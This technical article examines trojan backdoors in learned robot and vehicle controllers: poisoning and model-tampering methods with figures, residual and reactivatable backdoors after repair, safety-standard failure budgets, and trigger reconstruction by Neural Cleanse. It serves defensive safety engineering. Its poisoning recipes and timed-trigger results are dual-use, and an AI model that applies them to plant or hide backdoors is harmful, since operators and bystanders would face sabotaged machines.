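# Residual backdoor failure after trojan removal, and how much of it a learned controller may have

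## What a backdoor in a controller is, and what can remain after removal

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a coloured patch in an image, an object on a workbench, a phrase or a combination of sensor readings. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as an untampered one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, where the result is a wrong label. Less of it covers learned controllers, also called policies, which are neural networks that repeatedly take in measurements such as position, speed or a camera image and output actions such as wheel speeds or steering.

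Someone who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it, for instance by retraining the network or cutting parts out of it. These repairs usually make the trigger less effective, but they often leave something behind. Whether a repaired vehicle, robot or plant controller may return to service depends on what remains and how much.

Nearly all of this research uses two measurements. Clean performance is how well the model does its task with no trigger present. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a trigger for classifiers as a function π that moves an input x by at most some small distance ε₁ and makes the classifier give π(x) the attacker's chosen label with probability at least 1 − ε₂. The ASR is the test estimate of that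 probability.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) gives a matching pair of conditions for robots. The policy shifts towards the attacker's objective whenever the robot observes the trigger object, and reverts to its intended behaviour whenever it does not. The requirement that the trigger be a small change fits controllers less well. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023), the trigger is a combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and it makes the car accelerate into the one in front. Another driver can activate this backdoor by creating that traffic situation, without tampering with the car's inputs.

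### How a backdoor gets in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks on a model during training. It distinguishes poisoning that degrades the model on all inputs, which standard performance figures usually reveal, from poisoning that affects only a small set of inputs. A backdoor is of the second kind, and an attacker can plant it through the training data, the labels, the model itself or the source code.

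An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, using a simulated racing car and behavioural cloning, a method in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. They added a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of some frames in which the expert had pressed the gas, and left the recorded actions unchanged. With 5% of the gas frames poisoned, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policy pressed the gas 96% of the time when the patch was in view, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Without the patch, the poisoned policy's mean reward was 839 and the unpoisoned policy's was 841, a difference too small for an acceptance test to pick up.

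Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, did the same on two commercial robot arms. The triggers were real objects that someone might leave in a workshop. They modified five demonstrations, a tenth of the set. The arms then dropped a screw or a reel of solder wire mid-lift in eight to ten of ten triggered trials, depending on the arm and the task, and completed the task in eight to ten of ten trials without the trigger. The trials were few, but they show that the effect also occurs outside a simulator.

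An attacker can also plant a backdoor through a supplier. A company may train its robot on data from somebody else's learned simulator, and *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* describes an attack that exploits this. An attacker may also tamper with the finished model instead of the data.

### The warehouse robot

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) describes an example of tampering, done entirely in simulation, that is small enough to follow in full. The robot is a two-wheeled platform common in warehouses. In the paper's scenario, it drives the aisles of a shop, scans stock and returns to a charger.

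The controller is a neural network trained to copy a conventional geometric controller, which sets the forward speed in proportion to how far the goal lies ahead of the robot and the turning speed in proportion to how far it lies to the side. The training data came from running the geometric controller to 200 random targets and logging about 100,000 time steps. The network learned to reproduce its wheel speeds from five numbers: the robot's x and y position, its heading, and the goal's x and y position. It followed the test path almost as closely as the original, with an accumulated tracking error of 57.84 against 54.82.

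Beside this network sits a second, much smaller one, with some 4,600 parameters against 100,000 (going by the layer sizes). It receives the same five numbers and puts out a single multiplier, m. The motors receive the controller's commands times m:

ω′(left) = m · ω(left), ω′(right) = m · ω(right)

The second network was trained to output m = 1, which has no effect, everywhere except in a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging point at (350, 350) cm. In one of two attacks, m dropped to 0 inside the square and the robot stopped at (342, 346), about 9 cm short of the charging point, which staff would probably take for a docking fault. In the other, m jumped to 10 and the wheel speeds rose sharply next to the charger. The simulator models only the robot's motion, so the run shows the surge in speed, but a collision can only be inferred.

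The attacker in this scenario tampers with the model during manufacture or in a remote software update, and needs no access to the robot or its sensors afterwards. The robot drives to the trigger by itself whenever it needs charging, so its exposure rate (how often the controller encounters the trigger per operating hour) is high, even though the trigger covers a tiny part of the floor.

Younesi and colleagues measure the effect by averaging the gap between m and its normal value across time steps, then dividing by the range of m in the training data. A value of 0 means no interference, and 1 means full interference.

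| Attack | Inside the square | Outside the square |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops (m = 0) | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| Wheel commands times ten (m = 10) | 0.925 | 0.034 |

The separation is clear, but m ranges from 1 to 10 in the speed-up attack, so even a score of 0.034 corresponds to an average deviation of about 0.3, or a 30% error in wheel speed if it were spread evenly over the drive. It probably isn't spread evenly, since the plotted multiplier stays close to 1 until the robot arrives, which suggests a few bad steps near the edge of the square. More importantly, the score is not an ASR, because it averages over moments and does not count trials that ended badly. A repair that lowered the stopping attack's score from 0.9 to 0.1 might leave a robot that always docks slightly slowly, or one that docks normally on most approaches and stops completely on the rest.

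### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong label

A classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next picture, but a controller works in a closed loop, where each action moves the robot and the next measurements come from its new position. The stopping attack depends on this loop. When m is 0, the wheels do not turn, so 0.2 seconds later the robot is still inside the square and m is 0 again. One bad output therefore stops the robot permanently. When m is 10, the robot moves ten times as far per step as it otherwise would, so it may leave the square within a few steps and get its normal multiplier back. The harm then depends almost entirely on what is close enough for the robot to hit.

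Kalra and colleagues measured how much the moment matters. They allowed an attacker 100 activations of the red patch. Spread at random over the drive, these lowered the mean reward from 833 to 795. Then the authors saved the same 100 activations for moments when the policy was nearly certain of its action and that action was something other than gas, on the reasoning that in such moments only one action will do. The mean reward fell to −4,732, with a standard error of almost 1,200, so the drives differed a great deal among themselves. Extra gas on a straight road does little. In a sharp bend it takes the car into situations that the expert's recordings never covered, and there a cloned policy goes on making mistakes after the trigger has gone. (The effect is not always so violent. With a patch of random noise as the trigger, well-timed activations took the reward from 858 to 577.)

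So a controller's ASR, counted per activation, is a rather poor measure of harm. The residual failure rate is more useful. It is the probability that a triggered trial still ends in failure after removal, with failure defined for each system. For the warehouse robot, failure might mean not reaching the charging point within a minute, or exceeding walking pace within a metre of the charger. The maximum acceptable rate should be set before the repair starts.

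### Three things that go by the name of residual

An operator might try to remove the backdoor from the warehouse robot's controller by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on clean data. If the second network is visible as a separate block, deleting it is better because that restores the original controller exactly. Removal is harder when both networks arrive as a single opaque file, or when the backdoor came in through the data and shares its weights with everything else. Younesi and colleagues tested no repair, so the robot is only an illustration here, and the evidence comes from other systems. "Residual" covers any remaining success of the known trigger, a latent backdoor, and triggers that nobody has tried. A test for one of these can easily miss the others.

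The plainest kind of residual failure is leftover success, where the attack still works some of the time. The robot used to stop short of the charger every time, and now it does so one time in twenty. The right way to measure this is to send the repaired robot to the charger many times, from different sides, and count how often it stops short. Zhang and colleagues ran repeated trials with a fine-tuned robot arm on a sorting task. Across three fine-tuning runs of increasing size, the attacker's behaviour still appeared in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 triggered trials. Five trials are too few to tell 60% from 80%. But the arm never completed the sorting task in any run's 5 trials, so at least one trial in each run failed in a way the attacker had not chosen. The attack success rate (ASR) after the largest run was 60%, even though the arm failed the task every time.

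Some of the failures in such a count may have nothing to do with the backdoor. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that controllers use for training or planning. As a check, it tested the trigger on controllers built on clean world models that had gone through the same fine-tuning repair. Most hardly reacted, and a simulated walker scored 940 with or without the trigger. On one task, Reacher, success fell from 81% to 52% because the trigger patch interfered with the task, although the actions showed no tendency towards the attacker's target. A count of triggered failures therefore needs to be compared with the same count for a clean controller. For the warehouse robot, that means counting how often the untampered network misses the charger when shown the trigger.

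A latent backdoor can be present when that count is zero. Suppose fine-tuning has changed only the last layer of the robot's second network. The earlier layers still distinguish the square around the charger from the rest of the floor, but the last layer no longer uses the distinction, and m stays at 1. The robot docks perfectly a thousand times. Then a software update shifts a few weights in the last layer, and the stop comes back. More docking runs before the update would not have revealed the backdoor. Finding it requires examining the inside of the network, or deliberately disturbing the network and checking whether the stop returns.

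Image classifiers do behave like this. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that standard repairs had brought to a low ASR and trained them for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. After two of the strongest repairs, the ASR rose again to about 82% and 85% on average. The same training left the ASR low in clean models and in models that had been repaired using the exact trigger with correct labels. This comparison rules out the explanation that five passes are enough to teach any model the backdoor from scratch.

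Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured the activity of backdoor-related neurons on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Repaired models could score high even when their ASR was close to zero. They conclude that the backdoor is still there but is not being activated, and they could reactivate it with a slightly altered trigger. An attacker can also plan for this. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), the attack first hides the backdoor, lowering the ASR to between 0.07% and 0.60%, and later fine-tuning restores it. For one of the more complex triggers, the ASR returned to between 49% and 85%, depending on the network. A tester who relied on the ASR before fine-tuning would have passed the model. None of these experiments involved a controller, and it is unclear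 how far the numbers carry over, but there is no obvious reason why a closed loop would make hidden traces less likely.

Removal can also leave triggers that nobody has tried. The robot's second network might also respond to another square on the far side of the shop, or to the charger only when the robot approaches from the north with a particular goal. Tests at the known square would not detect either trigger, no matter how many were run or how carefully someone had checked that the known behaviour could not return. The boundary with latent backdoors is not sharp, because a slightly altered trigger could count as either. The practical difference is that finding an untried trigger requires searching inputs far from the known one.

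Abad and colleagues searched in this way on image classifiers. One repair had cut the original trigger's ASR to 7–10% and another to 8–21%, close to chance with ten classes. They then computed small changes to each image that pushed the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger had. These changes still produced the attacker's label in 63–85% of cases after the first repair and 74–87% after the second. These percentages probably overstate the backdoor's contribution, because some of the successes may come from ordinary weaknesses that every such network has. Min and colleagues found that similar perturbations also fooled a clean model until they added a term to prevent it. The distinction may matter less to someone approving a controller than to a researcher, since the robot fails either way, but it does matter for deciding whether more removal would help.

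How much of the input space a search can cover depends on the size of the input. On a floor 4 metres square, with positions and goals on a 20 cm grid and headings every 10 degrees, the warehouse robot has 400 × 400 × 36 input combinations, about 5.8 million. A computer can run a network this small on all of them in minutes, although a trigger narrower than the grid spacing could still fall between the points. Kalra and colleagues' racing car takes in a 96 by 96 pixel colour image at every step, which is 27,648 numbers, too many for a grid to cover.

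## Setting the acceptable level before the repair

An operator who waits until after the repair to set the acceptable level will probably approve whatever the repair achieved. If fine-tuning cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 96% to 2%, an operator impressed by the drop can easily forget to ask whether a vehicle that obeys an attacker one time in fifty should be on the road. The operator should base the limit on how much harm they are prepared to take responsibility for. Safety engineers have set numerical limits on tolerable harm since the 1960s. Those limits apply fairly well to triggers that a machine meets by accident, but badly to triggers that someone presents on purpose.

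### Targets for aircraft, plants and cars

Aviation has the strictest numerical limits on failure. The current US guidance for airliners and other large aeroplanes is the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 version. It grades each failure condition (a state caused by one or more failures or errors) by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and permits lower probabilities for conditions with worse effects.

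| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | on the order of 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ |

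Because the limits are stated as "on the order of" a value, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. It requires no calculation for minor conditions. The 10⁻⁹ limit means one event in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would accumulate 90 million hours, so at exactly this limit the event would occur in about one such fleet in eleven.

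The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from rough estimates. When the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together was 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft at once, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in its guidance, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA nevertheless plans to apply the figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically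 and carry passengers over congested areas.

The method is more useful to a warehouse operator than the number is. Suppose a site decides that faults in the control system may cause at most one serious injury per ten million robot hours, and its engineers list ten ways such an injury could happen. Splitting that limit equally allows each one 10⁻⁸ injuries per robot hour. People may dispute these inputs, but they can do so before anyone has spent money on a repair.

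The general standard for industrial plants and machinery is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest, and uses two scales to measure failure. For functions that wait for an emergency and have to act at most once a year, such as a shutdown valve, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

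| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A learned controller that steers a robot all day belongs on the hourly scale. A separate monitor that cuts the power when the controller misbehaves could belong on the on-demand scale if it rarely has to act.

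Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D by how severe the injury would be, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could avert the harm. For random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, the 2018 edition sets a target of below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at levels B and C, but sets no target for level A.

The bands above come from the second edition of IEC 61508, whose software part appeared in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). A third edition is far advanced. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026. In Europe, the latest amendment listed in EASA's *CS-25 Large Aeroplanes* is Amendment 28, of December 2023, but the derivation of 10⁻⁹ above comes from the guidance in Amendment 27. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 28* revised the material on development assurance,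 among other topics, so anyone preparing a European application should work from the newer text.

### What the numbers leave out

Engineers apply these rates to random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but thousands of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, which manufacturers can measure and engineers can use in calculations. Adding a second relay helps because two relays seldom fail in the same hour.

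A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, data or software and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so its rate depends on how often those conditions occur. The warehouse robot with the stopping attack, for example, fails whenever it enters the square around the charging point and drives normally elsewhere, so its failures per hour depend on how often it goes to charge. Adding a second copy of the same network would not help, because both copies would stop in the same square.

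The FAA defines an error, such as a design mistake, as something that can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Its probability figures apply only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable". The FAA relies on development assurance to deal with errors, meaning planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers found and corrected their mistakes. The rigour of this work depends on how severe the effects could be. The FAA reasons that testers can check every state of a simple system, but for a complex one they either cannot determine all the states or cannot run that many tests.

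IEC 61508 has a similar division. A component's systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, expresses confidence in how its developers avoided and controlled systematic faults. For the third edition, IEC has clarified the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved, and has extended the software requirements for reaching SC 3 and SC 4. The machinery standard IEC 62061 is closer to the warehouse robot. IEC (2026) lists among its contents independence requirements for software verification, which again govern who checks the work and how.

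A backdoor is a systematic fault, and it is also intended. Development assurance is designed to find mistakes, which people do not usually try to hide, whereas an attacker takes care to hide a backdoor. The racing-car policy that Kalra and colleagues poisoned had learned from correct actions only, and without the trigger it drove as well as a clean one. A reviewer who checked whether the training followed the agreed procedure and whether the car drove well would have found no problem with either. Good process still matters, particularly control over where data and model files come from, but a high grade for rigour is weaker evidence against a planted fault than against an accidental one.

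The aviation texts also leave attackers out of the calculation. Analysts have to consider external events such as gusts, icing and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, and EASA also excludes sabotage. Aviation covers security in separate documents, and IEC refers users of IEC 61508 to a separate technical report on coordinating safety with security.

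Neither aviation text limits how often a trigger may cause a failure. Nor do the tables in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, because they cover random hardware failures. A standard for a narrower class of equipment may set such a limit, but an operator working from these four documents has to derive one.

Some of aviation's qualitative rules transfer better than its numerical failure rates do. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it counts any set of failures as single if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Two redundant channels running the same repaired network would fall under that rule. The FAA also generally does not accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic when combined with an operating condition, unless the condition is extremely remote. The backdoored car from the first section accelerates into the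 vehicle in front at a certain combination of speeds and distance. If we treat a surviving backdoor as a failure, the trigger is an operating condition, and quite an ordinary one. An aircraft maker with the equivalent problem could not justify the design by showing that the residual ASR was small.

The FAA also warns that a calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. A backdoor already found in a controller seems clearly to count as such experience.

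### From an hourly budget to a residual failure rate

A backdoor has no rate of its own, but encounters with its trigger do, and this makes a conversion possible. Suppose a controller meets the trigger λ times per hour on average. A share r of these encounters ends in failure after the repair (the residual failure rate), and a share h of the failures harms someone. Over T hours the operator should expect λT encounters, λTr failures and λTrh harmful events. Dividing by T gives the harm rate:

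harm rate = exposure rate × residual failure rate × probability of harm given failure

H = λ · r · h

If the budget for harm is B per hour, the highest acceptable residual failure rate is

r = B / (λ · h)

The FAA's method is similar. Its calculation of an average probability per flight hour includes conditional probabilities wherever harm requires a sequence of events. For a system that protects against an outside event, the method accounts for the system's reliability together with the probability of that event.

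This calculation uses the warehouse example's budget of 10⁻⁸ per hour and assumes that half of all failures harm someone. If the trigger is an unusual object that turns up by accident once in 10,000 hours, the exposure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the repaired controller may fail in at most 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or one in 5,000. If somebody deliberately presents the trigger once an hour, the limit falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

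| Exposure to the trigger | Per hour | Highest residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| By accident, once in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| By accident, once in 100 hours | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At every charging stop, every four hours | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One deliberate attempt per hour | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The controller and the repair are the same in every row, but differences in their surroundings change the limit by a factor of 10,000. An operator who quotes an acceptable ASR without an exposure rate therefore omits most of the calculation.

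The probability of harm varies nearly as much. When the robot's wheel commands jump tenfold at the charger, harm depends on whether anyone is close enough to get hit. Suppose someone is hit in one failure out of a hundred, and the robot charges every four hours. The limit on failures per charging stop is then 10⁻⁸ / (0.25 × 0.01) = 4 × 10⁻⁶. A repair that left the surge in one charging stop out of twenty would produce 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ harmful events per hour, or about one every 8,000 hours, which is 12,500 times the allowed rate. The stopping attack injures practically nobody. At one failure in twenty, it strands a robot every 80 hours, which the site should judge against a limit on lost work, so each kind of failure needs its own definition and limit.

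The formula is easy to misuse, and the errors mostly make a controller look safer than it is. The value of h has to come from the moments when the controller fails. Suppose half the encounters happen in empty aisles and half beside people, and the repair has removed the failure only in the empty aisles. Someone who uses the warehouse's average crowding will set h at 0.5, but every remaining failure happens beside a person, so the harm rate is twice the estimate. Likewise, the FAA says that when an analyst combines a random condition with a system failure, the two must be independent or the analysis must account for the link.

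Averaging over time can also hide a concentrated risk. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA wants the aircraft to meet the target for that phase and does not let the applicant average the risk over the whole flight. Instead, the applicant divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. The warehouse robot's approach to the charger is such a phase. If the robot charges once per eight-hour shift, averaging over the shift makes the risk per hour look eight times smaller than it is under the FAA's rule. An operator following that rule would set λ to 1.

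A controller can also have more than one trigger. Their harm rates add up to H = λ₁r₁h₁ + λ₂r₂h₂ + …, and this total has to fit within a single budget. Untested triggers belong in the sum too, but their values are unknown, so the limit for the known trigger should leave part of the budget for them.

Another weakness of using a product is that one very small factor can offset a bad one. At an exposure of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the formula would allow r = 1, which means returning the controller to service with the backdoor fully working. Aviation has a similar problem with latent failures, which stay hidden until a second failure exposes them. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA and EASA limit the individual failures as well as the combination. If the hidden failure is assumed to be present already, the other must be no more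 frequent than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any given visible failure may have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The applicant must also show that further redundancy is impractical.

In a worked example in the FAA circular, a hidden failure occurs at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 × 10⁻³. A visible failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability of both is 10⁻⁹. That combined probability looks acceptable, but the design fails because the hidden failure's probability exceeds 1 in 1,000.

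These rules concern equipment failures and apply to a backdoor only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. No maintenance check shows that a latent backdoor is gone, so it can stay hidden for the controller's whole life. An operator could adapt the rule by assuming that the backdoor survived the repair and requiring that the rarity of trigger encounters and the protection around the controller keep harm below 10⁻⁵ per hour on their own. The 10⁻⁸ budget would still apply to the best estimate. Using both limits keeps the safety argument from depending entirely on a test result that may be too optimistic.

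The repair also needs a limit for behaviour without the trigger. Suppose the unrepaired controller meets the accidental trigger once in 10,000 hours and always fails when it does, and half of those failures cause harm, giving 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour. If a repair removed the backdoor completely but damaged normal driving enough to add one harmful event per 10,000 hours, the repaired controller would cause twice as much harm as the original. The loss of clean performance might be too small to notice in an average score. When a certified aircraft is modified, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. A repair that changes weights throughout a network needs the same assessment, because all the earlier tests were run on a different network.

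### Why a small ASR is not a small probability of failure on demand

A residual ASR has to be converted before it can be read as a probability of failure on demand, even though both measure how often something goes wrong after a particular event. Without the conversion, a repair that leaves an ASR of 2% would appear to put the controller in the SIL 1 band, which runs from 1% to 10%, and a repair that leaves 0.5% would appear to reach SIL 2.

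*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* deliberately hid backdoors in image classifiers, then brought them back by fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, the backdoors' ASRs were all below 1% and fell in the SIL 2 and SIL 3 bands. Nobody proposed a SIL for these classifiers, but a rule based on ASR would give some of them its second-best grade even though the attacker had only switched the backdoor off, so the rule does not measure whether a backdoor has been removed.

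The problem is what makes up the 2%. A shutdown valve, for example, can seize without anyone noticing until a technician's annual test. If it seizes at a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it will on average have been stuck for half the interval when the technician finds it, so its average probability of failure on demand is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 2%. The valve is therefore stuck for about one week a year on average. Nobody knows which week, and the pressure in the pipe can rise during it. At the next test, the technician finds the fault and replaces the valve.

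A neural network that controls a robot normally gives the same output for the same input. A residual ASR of 2% therefore means that the trigger works in 2% of the conditions testers tried, perhaps certain angles, distances or lighting, and fails in the others. Sensor noise makes the boundary between these conditions less sharp, but the weak conditions remain. Annual checks don't remove them, and anyone who finds them can use them again.

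An attacker can also choose when the demand occurs. Emergencies in a process plant arise independently of the state of its shutdown valve, but an attacker can wait for a sharp bend or a crowded dock. In the racing-car experiment, well-timed activations did far more damage than the same number at random moments. Timing changes both h and r, so tests with randomly timed triggers underestimate them.

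Attackers can vary their attempts too. If each try succeeds with probability r and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At a residual ASR of 2.24%, this probability reaches about 50% after 31 tries and about 90% after 100 (1 − 0.9776¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who repeats the same try 100 times stays close to 2.24%, while someone who learns from each failure and adjusts the angle may need far fewer tries. The 90% is therefore a reference point for a persistent but unskilled attacker. At a residual rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit for the accidental trigger above, 100 independent tries would give about 2%.

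Suppose 1,000 vehicles with the same repaired controller all face one trigger on the same day. Because their networks are identical and their conditions similar, probably either nearly all of them will resist or nearly all will fail. If each instead had an independent 2% chance of failing, as with valves, about 20 would fail, and almost never more than 40. When an attacker picks a variant of the trigger blindly, the expected number of failures in the identical fleet is still 20, but it comes from a 2% chance of losing the whole fleet. An attacker who owns one such vehicle, or a copy of its software, can try variants in private until one works and then use that one everywhere, so the 2% affects only how long the search takes.

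When a trigger appears by accident, in conditions like those of the test, the residual ASR still behaves much like a probability of failure on demand. The operator can use it as r in the formula after deciding what counts as a failure. The two are no longer comparable when somebody chooses the conditions.

### Whether an attack should have a probability

The formula still needs an exposure rate for deliberate triggers, and there is a real disagreement about whether anyone should supply it.

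The case for putting a number on the likelihood of an attack starts with the fact that the operator must choose between defences anyway. Money spent on a better repair cannot also go to guarding the training data or fencing the charger, and comparing these options involves some view of how likely the attack is. Leaving sabotage out of a safety analysis does not avoid this, since it adds nothing to the total risk and a hurried reader will take the risk of sabotage to be zero. Insurers manage to stay in business while pricing cyberattacks every year from imperfect data.

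The operator does not need a precise attack rate either, and can instead solve the formula for the rate at which the decision would change. With a budget of 10⁻⁸, a residual failure rate of 2% and h = 0.5, that rate is 10⁻⁸ / (0.02 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁶ attempts per vehicle-hour. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles in constant use, this is about one attempt every six weeks. People who know the fleet and who might attack it may be able to say whether attacks are likely to be rarer than that, even if they could not defend a figure of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

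The objections are serious, though, because attackers choose when to act. They try more often when success is likely and the damage is large, so λ rises with r and h, and a product that treats the three as independent underestimates the risk. A history without attacks is also a poor guide to the future, since there may be no attempts before the trigger becomes known and hundreds in the week after somebody posts it online. A failure rate for relays stays roughly valid from one year to the next because publicity does not affect how often they fail.

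Aviation practice gives the sceptics some support. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of errors by flight crews or maintenance staff, even though they are trying to do the right thing and the industry has decades of records about them. An adversary's behaviour can hardly be easier to estimate. The FAA also exempted certain evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for it to determine the probabilities. It required particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Another objection is that a team under pressure to release a controller can obtain almost any limit by choosing λ, since the choice between an accidental and an hourly exposure changes the limit by a factor of 10,000.

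The objections seem decisive against using an estimated attack rate to pass a controller. They weaken the break-even calculation much less, because it can show that a controller is plainly unacceptable without anyone knowing the true rate, for example if even one attempt per decade would exceed the budget. They also mostly don't apply to r and h, which testers can measure by carrying out the attack themselves.

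This suggests setting a limit that assumes an attack will happen. The FAA treats ordinary operating conditions similarly. If an aircraft is designed to fly in cloud, the analyst should usually set the probability of meeting cloud to 1. For a backdoor, the operator could decide how many attempts an attacker might make before somebody noticed, and then cap the chance that any of them succeeds. With 100 attempts and a cap of 1%, the residual failure rate must be no more than about 10⁻⁴ per attempt. This calculation does not need an attack frequency, but the operator has to justify the figure of 100, for example by arguing that a robot that behaves oddly will go to the workshop within a day. The limit should apply to the most effective variants of the trigger that testers can find, since an average over random variants would repeat the mistake of the SIL comparison. It also assumes that the attacker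 cannot practise on a copy of the controller beforehand. If the attacker can, the number of attempts is effectively unlimited and the cap is meaningless.

If an attacker can keep trying, the hourly budget again requires a residual failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is too low to demonstrate in any practical number of trials. The operator can still change the other terms. If a speed limit enforced outside the network reduced the probability of harm from 0.5 to 10⁻⁴, the acceptable residual failure rate at one attempt per hour would rise to 10⁻⁴, which a large test campaign in a simulator could plausibly check.

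## Finding out whether a controller has a backdoor

The limits in the last section assume that the operator knows the trigger. More often an operator has a trained network, some clean data and a suspicion, perhaps because a supplier had a security breach or because the robot once did something nobody could explain. Detection methods look either for the trigger or for traces that planting it left in the network's weights.

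A simpler check should come before either. Anyone who can read the network's definition can compare it with the design the supplier claims to have used, and look for a part like the warehouse robot's second network, which an ordinary controller doesn't need. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, left backdoors built into the architecture out of its TrojAI detection programme because inspection exposes them fairly easily, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Younesi and colleagues are less confident, because an auxiliary network looks more innocent than an explicit malicious rule in the code. How easily inspection exposes such a backdoor probably depends on whether the reviewer has a reference design. Inspection can't help when the backdoor shares its weights with the rest of the controller,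 as it does after data poisoning, and the methods below are for that case.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, which was developed for image classifiers. For each label, it measures the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every input. Making a network read every traffic sign as "stop" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a small change is enough if someone has planted a backdoor that a small patch triggers.

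The tester picks a label y and collects clean images. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which says on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Applied to an image x, it gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

An optimiser then adjusts m and Δ together to minimise

error in classifying x′ as y + λ · |m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The first term pushes every image towards y and the second keeps the trigger small. The method tunes λ as it goes so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images. The tester repeats the search for every label.

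Every label ends up with some trigger, including in a clean model, so the tester has to decide which one is abnormally small. Wang, Yao and colleagues take the median trigger size, then the median distance of all the sizes from it (the MAD), and compute

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. A label counts as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. In the digit recogniser, the planted patch covered 16 pixels and the search found a trigger of size 12. If the median over all ten digits were 60 and the MAD were 8 (invented figures), the index would be 48 / 11.9, or about 4.

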